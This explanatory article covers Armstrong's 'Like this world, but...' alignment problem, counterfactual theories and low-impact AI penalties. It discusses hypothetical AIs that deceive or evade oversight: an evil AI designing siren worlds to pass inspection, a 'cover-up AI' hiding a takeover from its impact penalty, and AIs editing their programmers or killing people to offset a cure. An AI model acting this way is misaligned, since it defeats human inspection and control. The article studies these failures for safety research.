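# Stuart Armstrong's "Like this world, but..." problem

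## The request and how it goes wrong

The "Like this world, but..." problem is a difficulty in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. It arises when someone asks a powerful AI for a world that is the same as ours except that it has, say, no malaria or less poverty. Another person would understand the request, but as an instruction to a machine it leaves nearly everything unspecified. An enormous number of possible worlds (complete ways things could be, past, present and future) contain the requested change, and somebody has to specify which of them count as "like this world". A literal rule for choosing the most similar world can pick one that nobody wanted.

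The name comes from Stuart Armstrong's *Like this world, but...* (2017), a short post on LessWrong, a forum that carried much of the early writing on alignment. Armstrong is an AI safety researcher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. He later worked on how to extend an AI's concepts sensibly to unfamiliar situations, which he discusses in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

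### Armstrong's post

The post opens with a goal that Armstrong calls very unsafe: "AI, make this world richer and less unequal." He argues that people who give this instruction are not describing a world they would recognise. They understand cause and effect poorly, and many political positions, he says, seem to depend on denying that a trade-off exists. So there may be no plausible world that is richer and less unequal in the way the speaker has in mind. Even if there is one, a full description of it would look alien. So would a full description of our own world, since nobody knows all of its basic statistics, let alone the distributions behind them.

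Armstrong proposes reading the instruction as a description of the *difference* between two worlds. The phrase "richer and less unequal" then only has to describe the changes correctly. Everything else stays as it is in the present world, so the speaker doesn't have to list it or even know it.

To make this precise, Armstrong compares models of worlds instead of the worlds themselves. A model is a set of variables that are important to humans, each with a description in words, so "human happiness" is more likely to be included than "electron density of Saturn". He also assumes a test, A, which takes a person and a description and returns true if the description gives that person an understandable and accurate picture of a world, or of the difference between two worlds. If the models of two worlds match on all but a few variables, and the descriptions of those variables pass the test, then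 the list of changed variables is a good account of how the worlds differ.

Armstrong points out that this request can go wrong because some worlds are horrible to live in even though their models show every human alive, healthy, happy, free and equal. One reason for this mismatch is that a description like "human happiness" fits its variable only in worlds similar to ours. In a very different world, the variable can be high even if people aren't happy. The list of variables may also omit something that matters. Armstrong thinks this is especially likely because people tend to overlook the features of their lives that they never have to think about.

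To fix this, Armstrong proposes a second AI that acts as devil's advocate. Given a proposed world, it looks for an accurate statement about how that world differs from ours that the human would find important and that the variables don't already convey. Other AIs may defend the world, also using only accurate descriptions. If the devil's advocate loses, the world counts as well modelled. The instruction then refers to a well-modelled world that does well on a score for how far the variables have moved in the requested direction. Armstrong leaves open whether "does well" means the highest possible score, any score that is good enough (satisficing), or a random draw from the high scorers (quantilising).

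The proposal is a sketch, which Armstrong labels a putative idea. It belongs to a series that he indexed in *New(ish) AI control ideas* (2015), where he suggests, as a common theme, that if you want something from an AI, you have to define it and then code it, and you shouldn't expect to get it for free. The post falls short of that standard in places. The proposal depends heavily on the test A, and Armstrong simply assumes that a good enough one exists. The devil's advocate has to show that one description is *more* accurate than another, but A returns only true or false, so it can't rank two descriptions that both pass. The proposal also still relies on closeness, because the descriptions hold in worlds that "differ little" from ours, and Armstrong doesn't define how little or how to measure the difference.

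### Two ways for the rule to fail

Take the phrase at its plainest. Call our world w, and let C be the set of all possible worlds that contain the stated change. A closeness measure d gives the distance d(w, ω) between our world and any other world ω. The request then becomes a rule:

*Among the worlds ω in C, choose the one for which d(w, ω) is smallest.*

Armstrong doesn't state this rule. His definition takes the requested change as far as is useful and checks the result for unwelcome surprises, whereas this rule treats the change as given and alters everything else as little as possible. But it is the most literal reading of "like this world, but", and it confines all the vagueness about closeness to d, where it is easy to inspect.

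The rule can go wrong when a loophole in the wording of the stated change lets unintended worlds into C. If the change is "no human has malaria", then C includes worlds without humans. Depending on how the AI checks for malaria, it may also include worlds where doctors have agreed to call the disease something else. Requiring similarity to our world helps with the empty worlds, which are very far from ours on any reasonable measure, but it makes the renaming problem worse, because a world where only a word has changed is very close to ours. Tightening the wording fixes any particular loophole that someone has noticed.

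The rule can also go wrong through d, and here perfect wording is no protection. Suppose everyone agrees on exactly what "without malaria" means. To measure closeness, score our world on three features: total deaths, clinic activity and the burden of other diseases. Set each at 10, and let the distance to another world be the sum of the differences. (The numbers are invented; what matters is how they combine.)

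| World | Total deaths | Clinic activity | Other diseases | Distance from ours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our world | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Malaria gone, with the benefits | 7 | 8 | 10 | 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 |
| Malaria gone, new disease in its place | 10 | 10 | 11 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |

The person who made the request wanted the second row, but the rule selects the third. In a world without malaria, fewer people die and fewer fill the clinics. The measure counts each of these improvements as a departure from our world, so the rule penalises the benefits that motivated the request. A new disease that kills the same people and fills the same beds returns the numbers to their values in our world.

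This outcome and the renamed disease are both perverse instantiations, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for outcomes that meet the wording of a goal but defeat its purpose.

The obvious fix is to give other diseases more weight. If deaths have weight a, clinic activity weight b and other diseases weight c, the intended world is at distance 3a + 2b and the replacement world at distance c. The intended world is therefore closer only if c is greater than 3a + 2b. With a and b both at 1, c must exceed 5. If the differences are squared before they are added, as statisticians often do, c must exceed 13, because the intended world's differences now add up to 9 + 4 = 13 while the replacement world's single difference is still 1.

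A weight above 5 would come from the person choosing it, who knows why anyone would want to be rid of malaria and picks a number that gives the right result. Physics doesn't supply the weight, and the purpose of the request appears neither in the words "without malaria" nor in the state of the world. Leaving the weights out doesn't avoid the problem, because the choice of units already sets them. If "other diseases" is scored in units a sixth of the size, the replacement world is at distance 6 instead of 1, with no change in the facts. The philosopher David Lewis had to rank kinds of similarity in much the same way to make sense of "what would have happened if". Anyone designing an AI that is supposed to change the world as little as possible, the aim of *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), faces the same question.

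Setting c at 6 makes the intended world beat the replacement disease, but it settles only that case. Suppose malaria vanishes while road accidents rise to kill and injure just as many people. Deaths, clinic activity and other diseases are all at 10, so the distance is zero. Changing the weights doesn't help, because none of the three features records accidents. Adding accidents as a fourth feature would fix this case, but not one where the extra deaths come from floods or violence. The example illustrates Armstrong's worry about missing variables.

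Armstrong's devil's advocate would do fairly well here. It could point out that "a new disease is killing the people malaria would have killed", which is accurate, more informative to the human than a score of 11, and important by anyone's standards. But a good advocate can also object to the intended world. If far fewer children die, populations grow, and schools, farmland and cities all change in ways that the three features miss and that people would call important. Armstrong has two partial answers. He suggests that the human might have to agree that the fact is important *and negative*, which would rule out some of these objections. He also notes that a model with more variables makes well-described worlds easier to find, though he wants some limit so that the list doesn't get ridiculous. With either answer, the missing weight now comes from a human's judgement of particular facts about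 a particular world, which seems better than taking it from a table of coefficients drawn up in advance.

### Why a better search makes it worse

A health ministry that wants to end malaria chooses among bed nets, vaccines, drugs and ways of killing mosquitoes. If it used the flawed measure from the table, it would do little harm, because every option leads to a world near the intended one, at a distance of about 5, and engineering a replacement disease is not among the options. The flaw becomes dangerous only when a more powerful search is wide enough to include the world at distance 1.

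Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, gave the best-known illustration in a 2007 essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a device with a small time machine that keeps resetting events until a specified outcome occurs. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user sets the pump to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, moving her away from the centre as specified. The pump searches a vast number of futures, without thought or malice, for one that scores well, and its scoring function didn't require her to be alive. Adding that requirement helps, but it leaves unspecified what state she is in and what happens to everybody else in the building.

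The user in Yudkowsky's story notices the problem at once, but Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) deals with worlds that pass inspection. He imagines an evil superintelligent AI that may only propose future worlds, each with an honest plan for bringing it about. Humans inspect the proposals and approve or reject them. The AI's best move is to design a siren world, which looks irresistible but conceals something hideous. It has many ways to do this because any set of inspection criteria is far simpler than a whole future.

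Armstrong then drops the malicious designer. If siren worlds are possible, they are among the possible futures whether or not anybody designs them, and a search through all of those futures for the one that best passes inspection can find them. The search will also find "marketing worlds", which need not hide anything on purpose. They rank highest because they are the best at seeming good, which is different from being good. For example, wiring people's mouths into a smile is a surer way to display maximal happiness than making them happy. The closeness measure d is an inspection criterion of this kind, and the world with the road accidents, at a distance of exactly zero, is a marketing world for "like this world".

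Armstrong's remedy is to search less. If you optimise over a thousand random worlds, you are very unlikely to find a siren world, but you are also unlikely to find a good one, for which he guesses you would need at least a trillion. He prefers to limit the search to realistic choices. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about humanity's future produce 2^25 worlds, about 33 million, few enough that probably none is a marketing world, provided that none of the decisions switches on an AI that is itself trying to pass the inspection. In the comments, he illustrated this by supposing that one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A random search of 10^110 worlds would then find around ten billion acceptable ones, with about a one in ten billion chance of including a bad one. Nobody knows the real fractions, and another commenter gave a reason to doubt that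 they are so far apart. Worlds run by an AI whose designers had nearly got its values right might look just like siren worlds, and they might be common.

The 2017 post received no comments on LessWrong, so the best objections to this way of thinking are in the comments on the siren worlds post. Paul Christiano, whose proposal had inspired that post, asked why anyone would make the search more powerful than the process that evaluates its results. This is a fair question, and the devil's advocate in the 2017 post looks like a partial answer, since it gives the human inspector an AI too.

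A different commenter argued that a world excellent on every listed point and terrible on the rest would take extra work to build. An AI asked to design a fast, efficient and durable car would not make it brick-shaped, even if the request left out aerodynamics, because a brick-shaped car can't be fast and efficient. The commenter thought the things people value in a society are connected in a similar way, so a world with real freedom, education and fairly shared wealth would probably also have little crime. The commenter accepted that a malevolent designer could do that extra work, so siren worlds were possible, but found marketing worlds implausible because they are supposed to arise without such a designer.

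Armstrong replied that a marketing world is optimised for getting chosen, not for freedom or education. Wherever real liberty and the appearance of liberty differ, the search selects the appearance. Control over how people look and behave is very useful for making a world look good, so he expected discreet and total control to be the default. The commenter answered that total control is incompatible with liberty, and that liberty is an obvious thing to put on the list. Armstrong said this was precisely the problem and invited the commenter to define liberty in code.

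The car argument is a good reason to expect that an AI of limited power, asked for several real goods at once, will deliver others that nobody mentioned. It gives much less support to "like this world, but". The argument relies on good things arriving together, as they do when malaria disappears, deaths fall and the clinics empty. But a rule that minimises distance counts the fall in deaths and the empty clinics as errors, so it favours a world where malaria is gone but just as many people die and the clinics stay full. Building such a world would take extra work, since somebody has to make the new disease, but the rule as written ignores that work. If d did include a term for effort, that term would need its own weight.

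## What "the same except for one thing" could mean

Philosophers have worked on a problem very close to choosing d for more than fifty years, because counterfactuals, ordinary claims about what would have happened if something had been different, seem to depend on it. An example is "If the alarm had gone off, she would have caught the train." To judge this claim, people imagine a world where the alarm went off and most other things stayed the same, and then ask whether she catches the train. A good theory of how they do this might also explain "like this world, but".

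### Closest worlds

Robert Stalnaker in 1968, and David Lewis a few years later, developed what became the standard theory of counterfactuals. An A-world is any possible world in which A is true, and "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in the A-worlds most similar to ours. The theory is so widely accepted that Alan Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), begins his attack on it by remarking that philosophers rarely agree this much.

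Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single closest A-world. Lewis disagreed, because nothing seems to settle whether Bizet and Verdi would both have been French or both Italian if they had been compatriots. He allowed ties and required C to hold in all the closest worlds, which makes both answers false. That works for judging whether a sentence is true, but an AI that has to produce a world must choose one, so it needs some way to break the tie.

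In 1975 Kit Fine raised a more serious objection. His example was the claim that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Suppose this is true and no holocaust ever actually happens. A world where Nixon presses the button, the signal fails and life goes on is far more like ours than a world in ruins, so the theory seems to make the claim false. The world with the replacement disease counted as closer to ours for the same reason.

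Lewis replied in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). He accepted that Fine's world is more similar to ours in the everyday sense, but denied that counterfactuals depend on that kind of similarity. To find the kind they do depend on, he imagined a world with deterministic laws and a button in perfect working order, and compared the ways Nixon might have come to press it.

In the world that Lewis wants to count as closest, history matches ours exactly until just before Nixon presses the button. Then a "tiny miracle" (an event that breaks the actual laws of nature) happens, perhaps a few extra neurons firing in his brain. After that, events follow the laws again and the missiles fly. Fine's world needs a second tiny miracle to stop the signal in the wire, and it still doesn't match ours exactly afterward. Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, the gin bottle is emptier, and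 light carrying the image of his finger is travelling into space. Removing every such trace would take a huge number of miracles of different kinds. A world where Nixon presses the button without any miracle would have to differ from ours throughout its past.

Lewis concluded that similarity has to follow these priorities, in this order:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of the laws.
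2. Make the region of space and time that matches our world perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters that people care about greatly.

Fine's world now loses, because its extra miracle buys only an approximate match, which is worth almost nothing.

Applying Lewis's list to a request would remove the reward for a replacement disease, because keeping the death toll roughly the same would no longer count in a world's favour. But an AI can't break the laws of nature, so every world it can bring about passes items 1 and 3. Only items 2 and 4 can distinguish between those worlds. Item 2 favours changing things as late as possible, and item 4 gives little or no weight to what people care about. Suppose the request is for a world like this one except that a certain factory is closed on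 Friday. Negotiating the closure would change many things in the weeks before. Blowing up the boiler on Thursday night would leave everything before then unchanged, so the explosion ranks higher on Lewis's list.

Lewis wasn't designing instructions for machines, so this is no criticism of him. He started from counterfactuals he already took to be true and looked for a similarity relation that fitted them, "not the other way around". Someone making a request could copy this method by starting from outcomes they already know they would accept, but if they could list those outcomes, they would hardly need the rule.

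### How the difference gets in

Lewis's miracles are hard to avoid, though they may seem extravagant. If the laws are deterministic, then the laws and the state of the world in the distant past together fix everything that happens later. So if someone had blinked once more this morning, either the past would have been different or a law would have been false. Lewis keeps the past the same and accepts that a law would have been false.

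Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, instead holds that the laws would have been the same and that history would have differed all the way back, but only in negligible microscopic ways until shortly before the blink. Lewis had doubted that such worlds exist, because small differences tend to grow into large ones. Dorr replies that in the best deterministic theories, later states depend continuously on earlier ones. If the past is finite, a starting state close enough to the actual one will therefore keep the two histories as similar as we like, for as long as we like. The growth of small differences then helps his case, because histories that are almost indistinguishable until a second before the blink can spread out widely during that second, and some of them will include the blink. For this last step Dorr relies partly on a conjecture from statistical mechanics, which he supports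 but doesn't prove.

For a request about the future, it hardly matters which philosopher is right, because the AI acts from now on, within the laws, and doesn't change the past. But both philosophers also have to say how the change comes about, and a request about the future raises the same problem.

Dorr's example is Fred, who tells Mary on the phone, "If I were there right now, I would give you a hug." Some worlds match ours until just before that moment, when a freak gust of air carries Fred to Mary. He would arrive befuddled or terrified, and probably wouldn't hug anyone. People instead imagine that Fred set out earlier and travelled in the usual way. Philosophers call this lead-up a ramp. Holguín and Teitel's *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals* (2024) describes people in New York who say that if they were at Wimbledon right now, they would be enjoying the tennis. This also assumes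 a ramp, because without one they would be bewildered or dead.

Holguín and Teitel think that no general rule will settle how long the ramp should be or what may change along the way, because counterfactuals depend too heavily on context. They borrow an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. If Caesar had been in command in Korea, would he have used catapults or atomic bombs? Either answer can be right, depending on whether the speakers hold fixed Caesar's knowledge or the weapons of the 1950s. If they are correct, no single closeness measure will work for every request, even for the same speaker, and an AI would have to work out from each conversation what to hold fixed.

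### Hájek against "most" and "similar"

Hájek thinks the whole approach is mistaken. His complaint about "most" applies to any ranking of worlds, not just a ranking by similarity. A rule that considers only the top-ranked worlds ignores all the others, however likely they are. If nobody tossed a fair coin, and worlds where it lands heads rank higher for any reason, then "if I had tossed it, it would have landed heads" counts as true, which is absurd. Similarly, "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" sounds false, but the theory makes it true for people who are much more likely to visit Rome, because the closest worlds are then all ones where they are in Rome.

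People's judgements also pose a problem for minimal-change theories. Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion pointed it out, and Lassiter (2025) takes it up in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*. In one example, a light is on when two switches are in the same position and off otherwise, and both switches are up. If the switches were not both up, the smallest change would be to flip one of them, which would turn the light off. But people also consider the case where both switches are down and the light stays on.

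To show a problem with "similar", Hájek imagines someone who arrives a minute early after a long journey. The most similar world in which they got lost is one where they got lost very briefly, so the theory implies that if they had got lost, they would have arrived on time. That is plainly wrong if the route has an easily missed turnoff that leads to a long delay. Lewis's list has the same problem, because under it worlds count as more similar the later they depart from actual history. Hájek didn't click his fingers last year, so the list implies that if he had clicked them at some point in the year, he would have done it at midnight on New Year's Eve. It also implies that if the billions of other people who never clicked theirs had all done so, they would have clicked in unison. The factory's boiler blew up on Thursday night because the list favours late departures in the same way.

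Hájek proposes to use chances instead. Choose a time t shortly before A, when things could still have gone either way. Then "if A were so, C would be so" is true when the chance of C given A at t is 1:

*ch*<sub>t</sub>(C | A) = 1

This is so demanding that it makes "If the cup had been released, it would have fallen" false, because there was a tiny chance that somebody would have caught it. Hájek accepts this result and says such claims are approximately true, which is good enough for conversation.

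Schwarz, in *Unspecific antecedents*, replies that the chance account looks like a similarity account, because it ranks worlds that obey our laws first and then orders them by how late they depart from actual history. Hájek anticipates this kind of translation and thinks it would be misleading. Schwarz also explains the "or" examples differently. People who hear "You may have tea or coffee" conclude that they may have either, although on the standard theory of "may" the sentence doesn't entail this. He suggests that the same general habit of conversation explains both cases, so the "or" examples need not count against the closest-worlds account.

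That is a good answer to Rome and Baghdad, but it doesn't address the midnight finger-clicks. Schwarz grants that cases with an unspecified time seem to cast doubt on every version of the similarity analysis. For someone making a request, the useful part of Hájek's argument is that a rule that always picks the closest world will often pick a freakish one. But chances measure how likely a world is, and the person making the request also needs it to be a world they want.

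### Setting a variable by hand

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed an approach that starts from a causal model instead of a ranking of worlds. The model consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. An intervention sets one variable by hand and cuts the arrows leading into it. The variable's causes stay as they were, and its effects follow from the new value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, causal modelling is now the most popular way to relate causation and counterfactuals.

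An intervention is different from learning that something has happened. Suppose that a strike at the factory has a probability of 0.01 and always closes it. If there is no strike, the factory still closes with probability 0.01, for other reasons. The total probability that it closes is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199. Someone who learns that the factory is closed should conclude that there is a strike with probability

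0.01 / 0.0199 ≈ 0.50.

Now suppose someone locks the gates for reasons unrelated to the workers. The factory is closed in this case too, but the probability of a strike is still 0.01, because closing the factory this way is no evidence about what the workers were planning. The lorries stay empty in both cases, but a picket line is likely only in the first.

People slip between these two ways of thinking without noticing. Lewis discusses Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse, because he is still furious. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there must have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. The first argument leaves the causes of Jim's request unchanged, as an intervention does. The second works back from the request to its causes, as we do when we learn that the factory is closed. Lewis regards the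 first as the standard reading.

"The same, except that the factory is closed" sounds much more like an intervention. Treating it as one improves on the rule that minimises d, because the effects of the change, such as the lives saved by ending malaria, follow from the causal model. But somebody has to supply that model and decide which variable to set.

### The juror and the brawl

Armstrong tested these readings on a single example in *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, a post about AI systems that reason from false suppositions. The reader is a juror in the trial of RM, who is accused of killing Tybalt C. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that RM took part in a street brawl with the Capulet gang. The judge interrupts to say that the conviction is spent and the jury must act as if RM was not involved. If RM did take part in the brawl, he is almost certainly of bad character,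 which, given the other evidence, makes him almost certainly guilty. The juror must decide exactly what to suppose.

Armstrong starts with the causal reading, which sets "RM was in the brawl" to false and cuts the arrows leading into it. But the juror still remembers what the journalist and the judge said, and a conspiracy might explain why they said it about a brawl RM had no part in. A conspiracy was very unlikely beforehand, but so was every other explanation. Suppose its prior probability was one in a thousand and it would certainly produce those statements. Suppose also that the statements had a one in a thousand chance if there was no conspiracy and RM wasn't involved. The conspiracy's probability then rises to about a half, by the same arithmetic as the strike. Since nobody needs a conspiracy to frame a guilty man, the juror starts to think RM is innocent, which is obviously not what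 the judge meant.

Pearl's full procedure for counterfactuals avoids this problem. It first infers what happened from the evidence, then sets the variable, and then works out the effects. The juror would infer that RM was in the brawl and that there was no conspiracy. Removing RM from the brawl would then remove the statements too, since his involvement caused them. Armstrong tests a version that sets the variable first, so it has to explain the evidence in a world that lacks its real cause.

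Armstrong's next worry also applies to the full procedure. Suppose RM has a tattoo that marks him as a member of the Montague gang, and the jury knows that every Montague took part in the brawl. If membership led to the brawl, an intervention that removes the brawl leaves RM in the gang, with his tattoo. But if the brawl was the initiation ceremony, removing it may also remove his membership. The answer therefore depends on which way the causal arrow points. Armstrong says there are multiple, equivalent ways to fill in such causal graphs, since most laws of physics work in both directions. This goes too far, because whether the brawl was an initiation is a fact about Verona. Someone could have tested it by keeping RM at home that night and seeing whether the gang still accepted him. But the juror can't run that experiment, and the tattoo is consistent with both possibilities.

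On the evidential reading, the juror treats RM's absence from the brawl as new information and cuts no arrows. The conspiracy remains, and the juror must now explain the tattoo too. Armstrong suggests a mad tattooist who works on people in their sleep. If Verona has such a tattooist, strange things are happening there, and perhaps RM is innocent.

Armstrong gets a sensible result by letting the juror give up some observations. In the closest world without RM in the brawl, the journalist and the judge said nothing about it and RM has no tattoo. The juror knows this world isn't the actual one, but it is an ordinary world, with no conspirators or tattooists. Finding it requires a distance measure between worlds, which Armstrong leaves for a possible later post, so the causal route again needs something like d.

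Even this fails for a juror who knows too much, such as a close friend of RM's who saw him plan the brawl for days and then watched it happen. The friend would have to disregard much of their own memory. Similarly, most people can easily suppose that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago, but a palaeontologist, who knows in detail why the figure is about 66 million, finds it very hard. Armstrong suggests reasoning from the closest model in which one isn't an expert, such as that of a generic juror judging a generic defendant. Which model is right depends on why someone is asking. The judge wants a fair trial, so the juror should ignore the brawl when assessing RM's character. If the 55 million figure came from a famous television commentator, the purpose might be just to imagine that the commentator is reliable, without considering the fossils.

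One commenter liked the post but thought that "most of the trick is crammed into that last bit", referring to how a program would find the common-sense model that the speaker has in mind. Another proposed giving a sub-agent a whitelist of permitted observations, so that it never learns what the judge wants ignored. This seems workable for a trial, where a judge can rule on each piece of evidence. But someone who asks for a less unequal world has no such list, so the AI would have to infer one from the purpose of the request.

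### Which variable, when, and by what means

Even with the right model, a request about the future has to name a variable. "Closed" could mean that the gates are locked, that the machines have stopped or that the firm no longer exists. Armstrong's "less unequal" is a harder case because inequality is a statistic computed from billions of incomes. Countless sets of incomes give the same figure, so there is no single quantity to set. Lassiter argues that this is a general problem for theories based on interventions, because the supposition often contains too little information to pick out one intervention. For example, "If the factory were not running at full capacity" leaves open every lower level of output.

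The request also has to specify when the change happens and how long it lasts. Closing the factory tonight, closing it next spring and closing it for one hour on Friday all make "the factory is closed" true at some moment, but they affect its workers very differently.

It also has to settle how the change is made. In a causal model, the modeller overwrites one variable and changes nothing else directly. An AI acting in the world has to work through some cause, and that cause will have other effects. The AI could buy the firm, bribe a safety inspector or cut the power, and a power cut might also black out a nearby hospital.

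Lassiter proposes that when a supposition could come true in several ways, people prefer the ways that are more likely given what they know about causes. This is plausible for suppositions and explains why nobody imagines Fred arriving on a gust of wind. It is less attractive as a rule for carrying out requests. Strikes account for about half of the factory's closures, so an AI that chose its means in proportion to their frequency would start a strike about half the time, even if the person who asked only wanted to give everyone a paid day off.

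## Low-impact AI and the choice of what to compare with

Someone who worries about how a powerful AI might close the factory can also tell it to change nothing else. Researchers working on low-impact AI try to build that instruction into the machine. They give the AI a goal and subtract an impact penalty, which grows as the world departs from a baseline, usually the course events would have taken if the AI had done nothing. This has the same structure as "like this world, but...", with the goal as the stated change and the penalty as the closeness measure. But the baseline moves with time, so the AI has no reason to stop children growing up. And because the AI weighs the goal against the penalty, it can choose to do nothing if every way of reaching the goal carries too large a penalty.

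### A random switch

Armstrong began work on low-impact AI in 2012 with *The mathematics of reduced impact*. If a superintelligent AI is loose and wants to fill the universe with paperclips, its goal is the most important fact about the future, and the winner of the next presidential election hardly matters by comparison. Knowing whether a low-impact AI exists, however, should hardly improve anyone's predictions. In February 2013, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* turned this idea into a deliberately unrealistic design to test whether it was coherent.

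The AI's task is to make a paperclip inside a box. After an hour, an antimatter bomb destroys the box, and a chaotic cloud of antimatter gas around it scrambles any small traces. Armstrong assumes that the AI could easily break out and spread across the universe, and even supplies it with useful tools. He wants a design that gives the AI no reason to do so.

To get a baseline, Armstrong splits the AI into a master and a disciple. The master can only write the disciple's program. After thirty minutes, a random process outputs X = 1 or X = 0 with equal probability. If X = 1, the disciple receives the program and starts work; if X = 0, nothing happens. Because the master writes the program before it knows X, it can consider both futures without assuming anything it knows to be false. An AI that tried to imagine it had never run would, like the juror at RM's trial, have to explain away a lot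 of evidence.

Let F be the part of the world from two hours after the start onward, and let w<sub>F</sub> be one way that F could go. The penalty for that future is

R(w) = |P(w<sub>F</sub> | X = 1) − P(w<sub>F</sub> | X = 0)|

and adding up these differences over all futures gives the total, R. The master maximises U − R, where U is 1 if the disciple makes at least one paperclip and 0 if it makes none. A disciple that does nothing scores 0. A disciple that takes over the universe to be sure of its paperclip gets a U very close to 1, but also, Armstrong hopes, a large R. If it makes one paperclip and stops, U is still close to 1, and R is about 0 because the master can't trace a paperclip's effects through the explosion and the gas. If the master is cleverer than expected and can trace some of them, R rises and doing nothing becomes more attractive. Armstrong counts this as a security feature.

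The design yields nothing useful, because the bomb destroys the paperclip and nobody observes the AI. One commenter doubted that the design could be made useful. The commenter argued that if people want the paperclip, getting it will change what they do, and a penalty weak enough to allow that might also allow a "cover-up AI", which makes the paperclip and then carefully takes over the world so that nobody finds out. Armstrong replied that R depends on the differences the AI can predict, whether or not people notice them. The commenter answered that the AI could accept a difference it knew about, as long as R stayed below 1.

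Another commenter correctly warned that R might be low for a small chance of an enormous impact. Suppose the disciple has a 1% chance of destroying the world and otherwise leaves everything as it was. This shifts 0.01 of probability from ordinary futures to ruined ones, so with equal weights R is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Now suppose it is certain to leave a distinctive scratch on a lamp post but is otherwise harmless. Every future with X = 1 contains the scratch and no future with X = 0 does, so R is 1 + 1 = 2, the highest possible value. The formula measures how easily the AI can tell the two sets of futures apart, which has little to do with how much the difference matters.

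### Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein need only one AI. The signal that starts it travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X now means that the signal gets through, and the baseline is the world given that it doesn't. The AI maximises

U = u − μR

where u is the goal and μ sets the weight of the penalty. They put an upper limit on u and make it easy to get close to, so the AI can't justify a vast impact by a vast gain.

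They offer several candidates for R. One of them ignores most details, including scratches on lamp posts. The designers choose millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treat two worlds as the same if all of these facts match. If V is a full list of their values, then

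R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where the maximum is over all possible lists. The hope is that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of the facts.

As written, the formula can miss that. Suppose the list has 100 independent yes-or-no facts, each as likely as not, plus whether any humans are alive. Each possible set of answers then has a probability of at most 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>. An AI that was certain to kill everyone would not change the probability of any set by more than this, so R would be practically zero. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the formula could work. Comparing the facts one at a time would catch this case.

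They also consider a large set of utility functions, meant to cover roughly everything people might care about, and define R as the biggest difference that learning X makes to the expected value of any of them. This deals with importance directly, but someone has to supply the set. Another idea is to measure how detectable the AI's effects are. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, they probably had little impact. Similarly, an ideal reasoner could receive a growing random sample of facts about the world fifty years from now, until the evidence favours one answer about whether the AI ran by ten to one. If the AI had remade the world, a tiny sample would be enough. Armstrong and Levinstein define R as the size of the sample needed, which seems backwards, since subtracting it would penalise the AI for being *hard* to detect.

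Even a good penalty R needs the right weight μ. The obvious method is to start with a μ so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI acts. Armstrong and Levinstein don't think this is especially safe. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose doing the job properly gives u = 0.9 and R = 3, while taking over the world gives u = 1 and R = 100. The AI starts doing the job when μ falls below 0.3 and doesn't prefer a takeover until μ is about 0.001, so a wide range of values works. But suppose the AI can hide the effects of a takeover well enough to reduce its R to 3.2. At μ = 0.32 both plans score below zero and the AI does nothing. At μ = 0.31 the job scores −0.03 and the takeover scores 0.008, so the AI takes over, and no other value of μ would make it do the job instead.

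One of their ways to permit a wanted impact doesn't rely on μ alone. The AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and if it never started, a random process picks one instead. If the chosen stock beats all the others, the AI's owners announce that the advice was good. The AI must then have a low impact *given that announcement*, so a world where its advice made them rich has to resemble one where a lucky random pick did. This works best for results that had a reasonable chance of happening anyway, which excludes goals like ending malaria.

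### Curing cancer and changing nothing else

*Low impact*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, considers an AI that has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. It finds problems even when it assumes the AI has a sensible measure of distance between outcomes.

The AI might keep the world's annual death rate constant by killing as many people as the cure saves. The replacement disease in the malaria example is the same kind of offsetting. Armstrong and Levinstein's list of billions of facts makes offsetting harder, because killings that restore one figure change others. But the cure also changes many of these figures, and a longer list penalises more of the cure's benefits.

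Chaos causes a different problem. Any action eventually changes the weather everywhere, so a measure that counts displaced air molecules soon reaches its maximum whatever the AI does. The penalty then gives the AI no reason to avoid deliberately causing a hurricane. Armstrong's answer is to compare forecasts. Cooking breakfast for a capricious voter might swing a close election, but if the AI couldn't have predicted this, its forecast is the same with or without the breakfast. Deliberately causing a hurricane does change the forecast. An objection on Arbital is that this would let an AI release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. The objection seems answerable, because the AI could still predict roughly how many people would be hurt, and the penalty could use that number.

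An AI might also decide that the surest way to keep the world on its expected course is to control it. It could edit its programmers so that they behave as they would have done otherwise, or spread across galaxies to hold everything in place. A critic of Armstrong's 2012 post therefore thought that a huge penalty would lead to an AI that exerts a great deal of power. Another commenter had a good reply. If the goal is worth at most 1 and doing nothing incurs no penalty, the AI will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. The penalty only has to be above 1 for galactic engineering and below 1 for something useful. This depends on an idle AI incurring no penalty, and an AI that is running but idle still differs from one that never started. Armstrong and Levinstein put their AI in a box partly to hide that difference.

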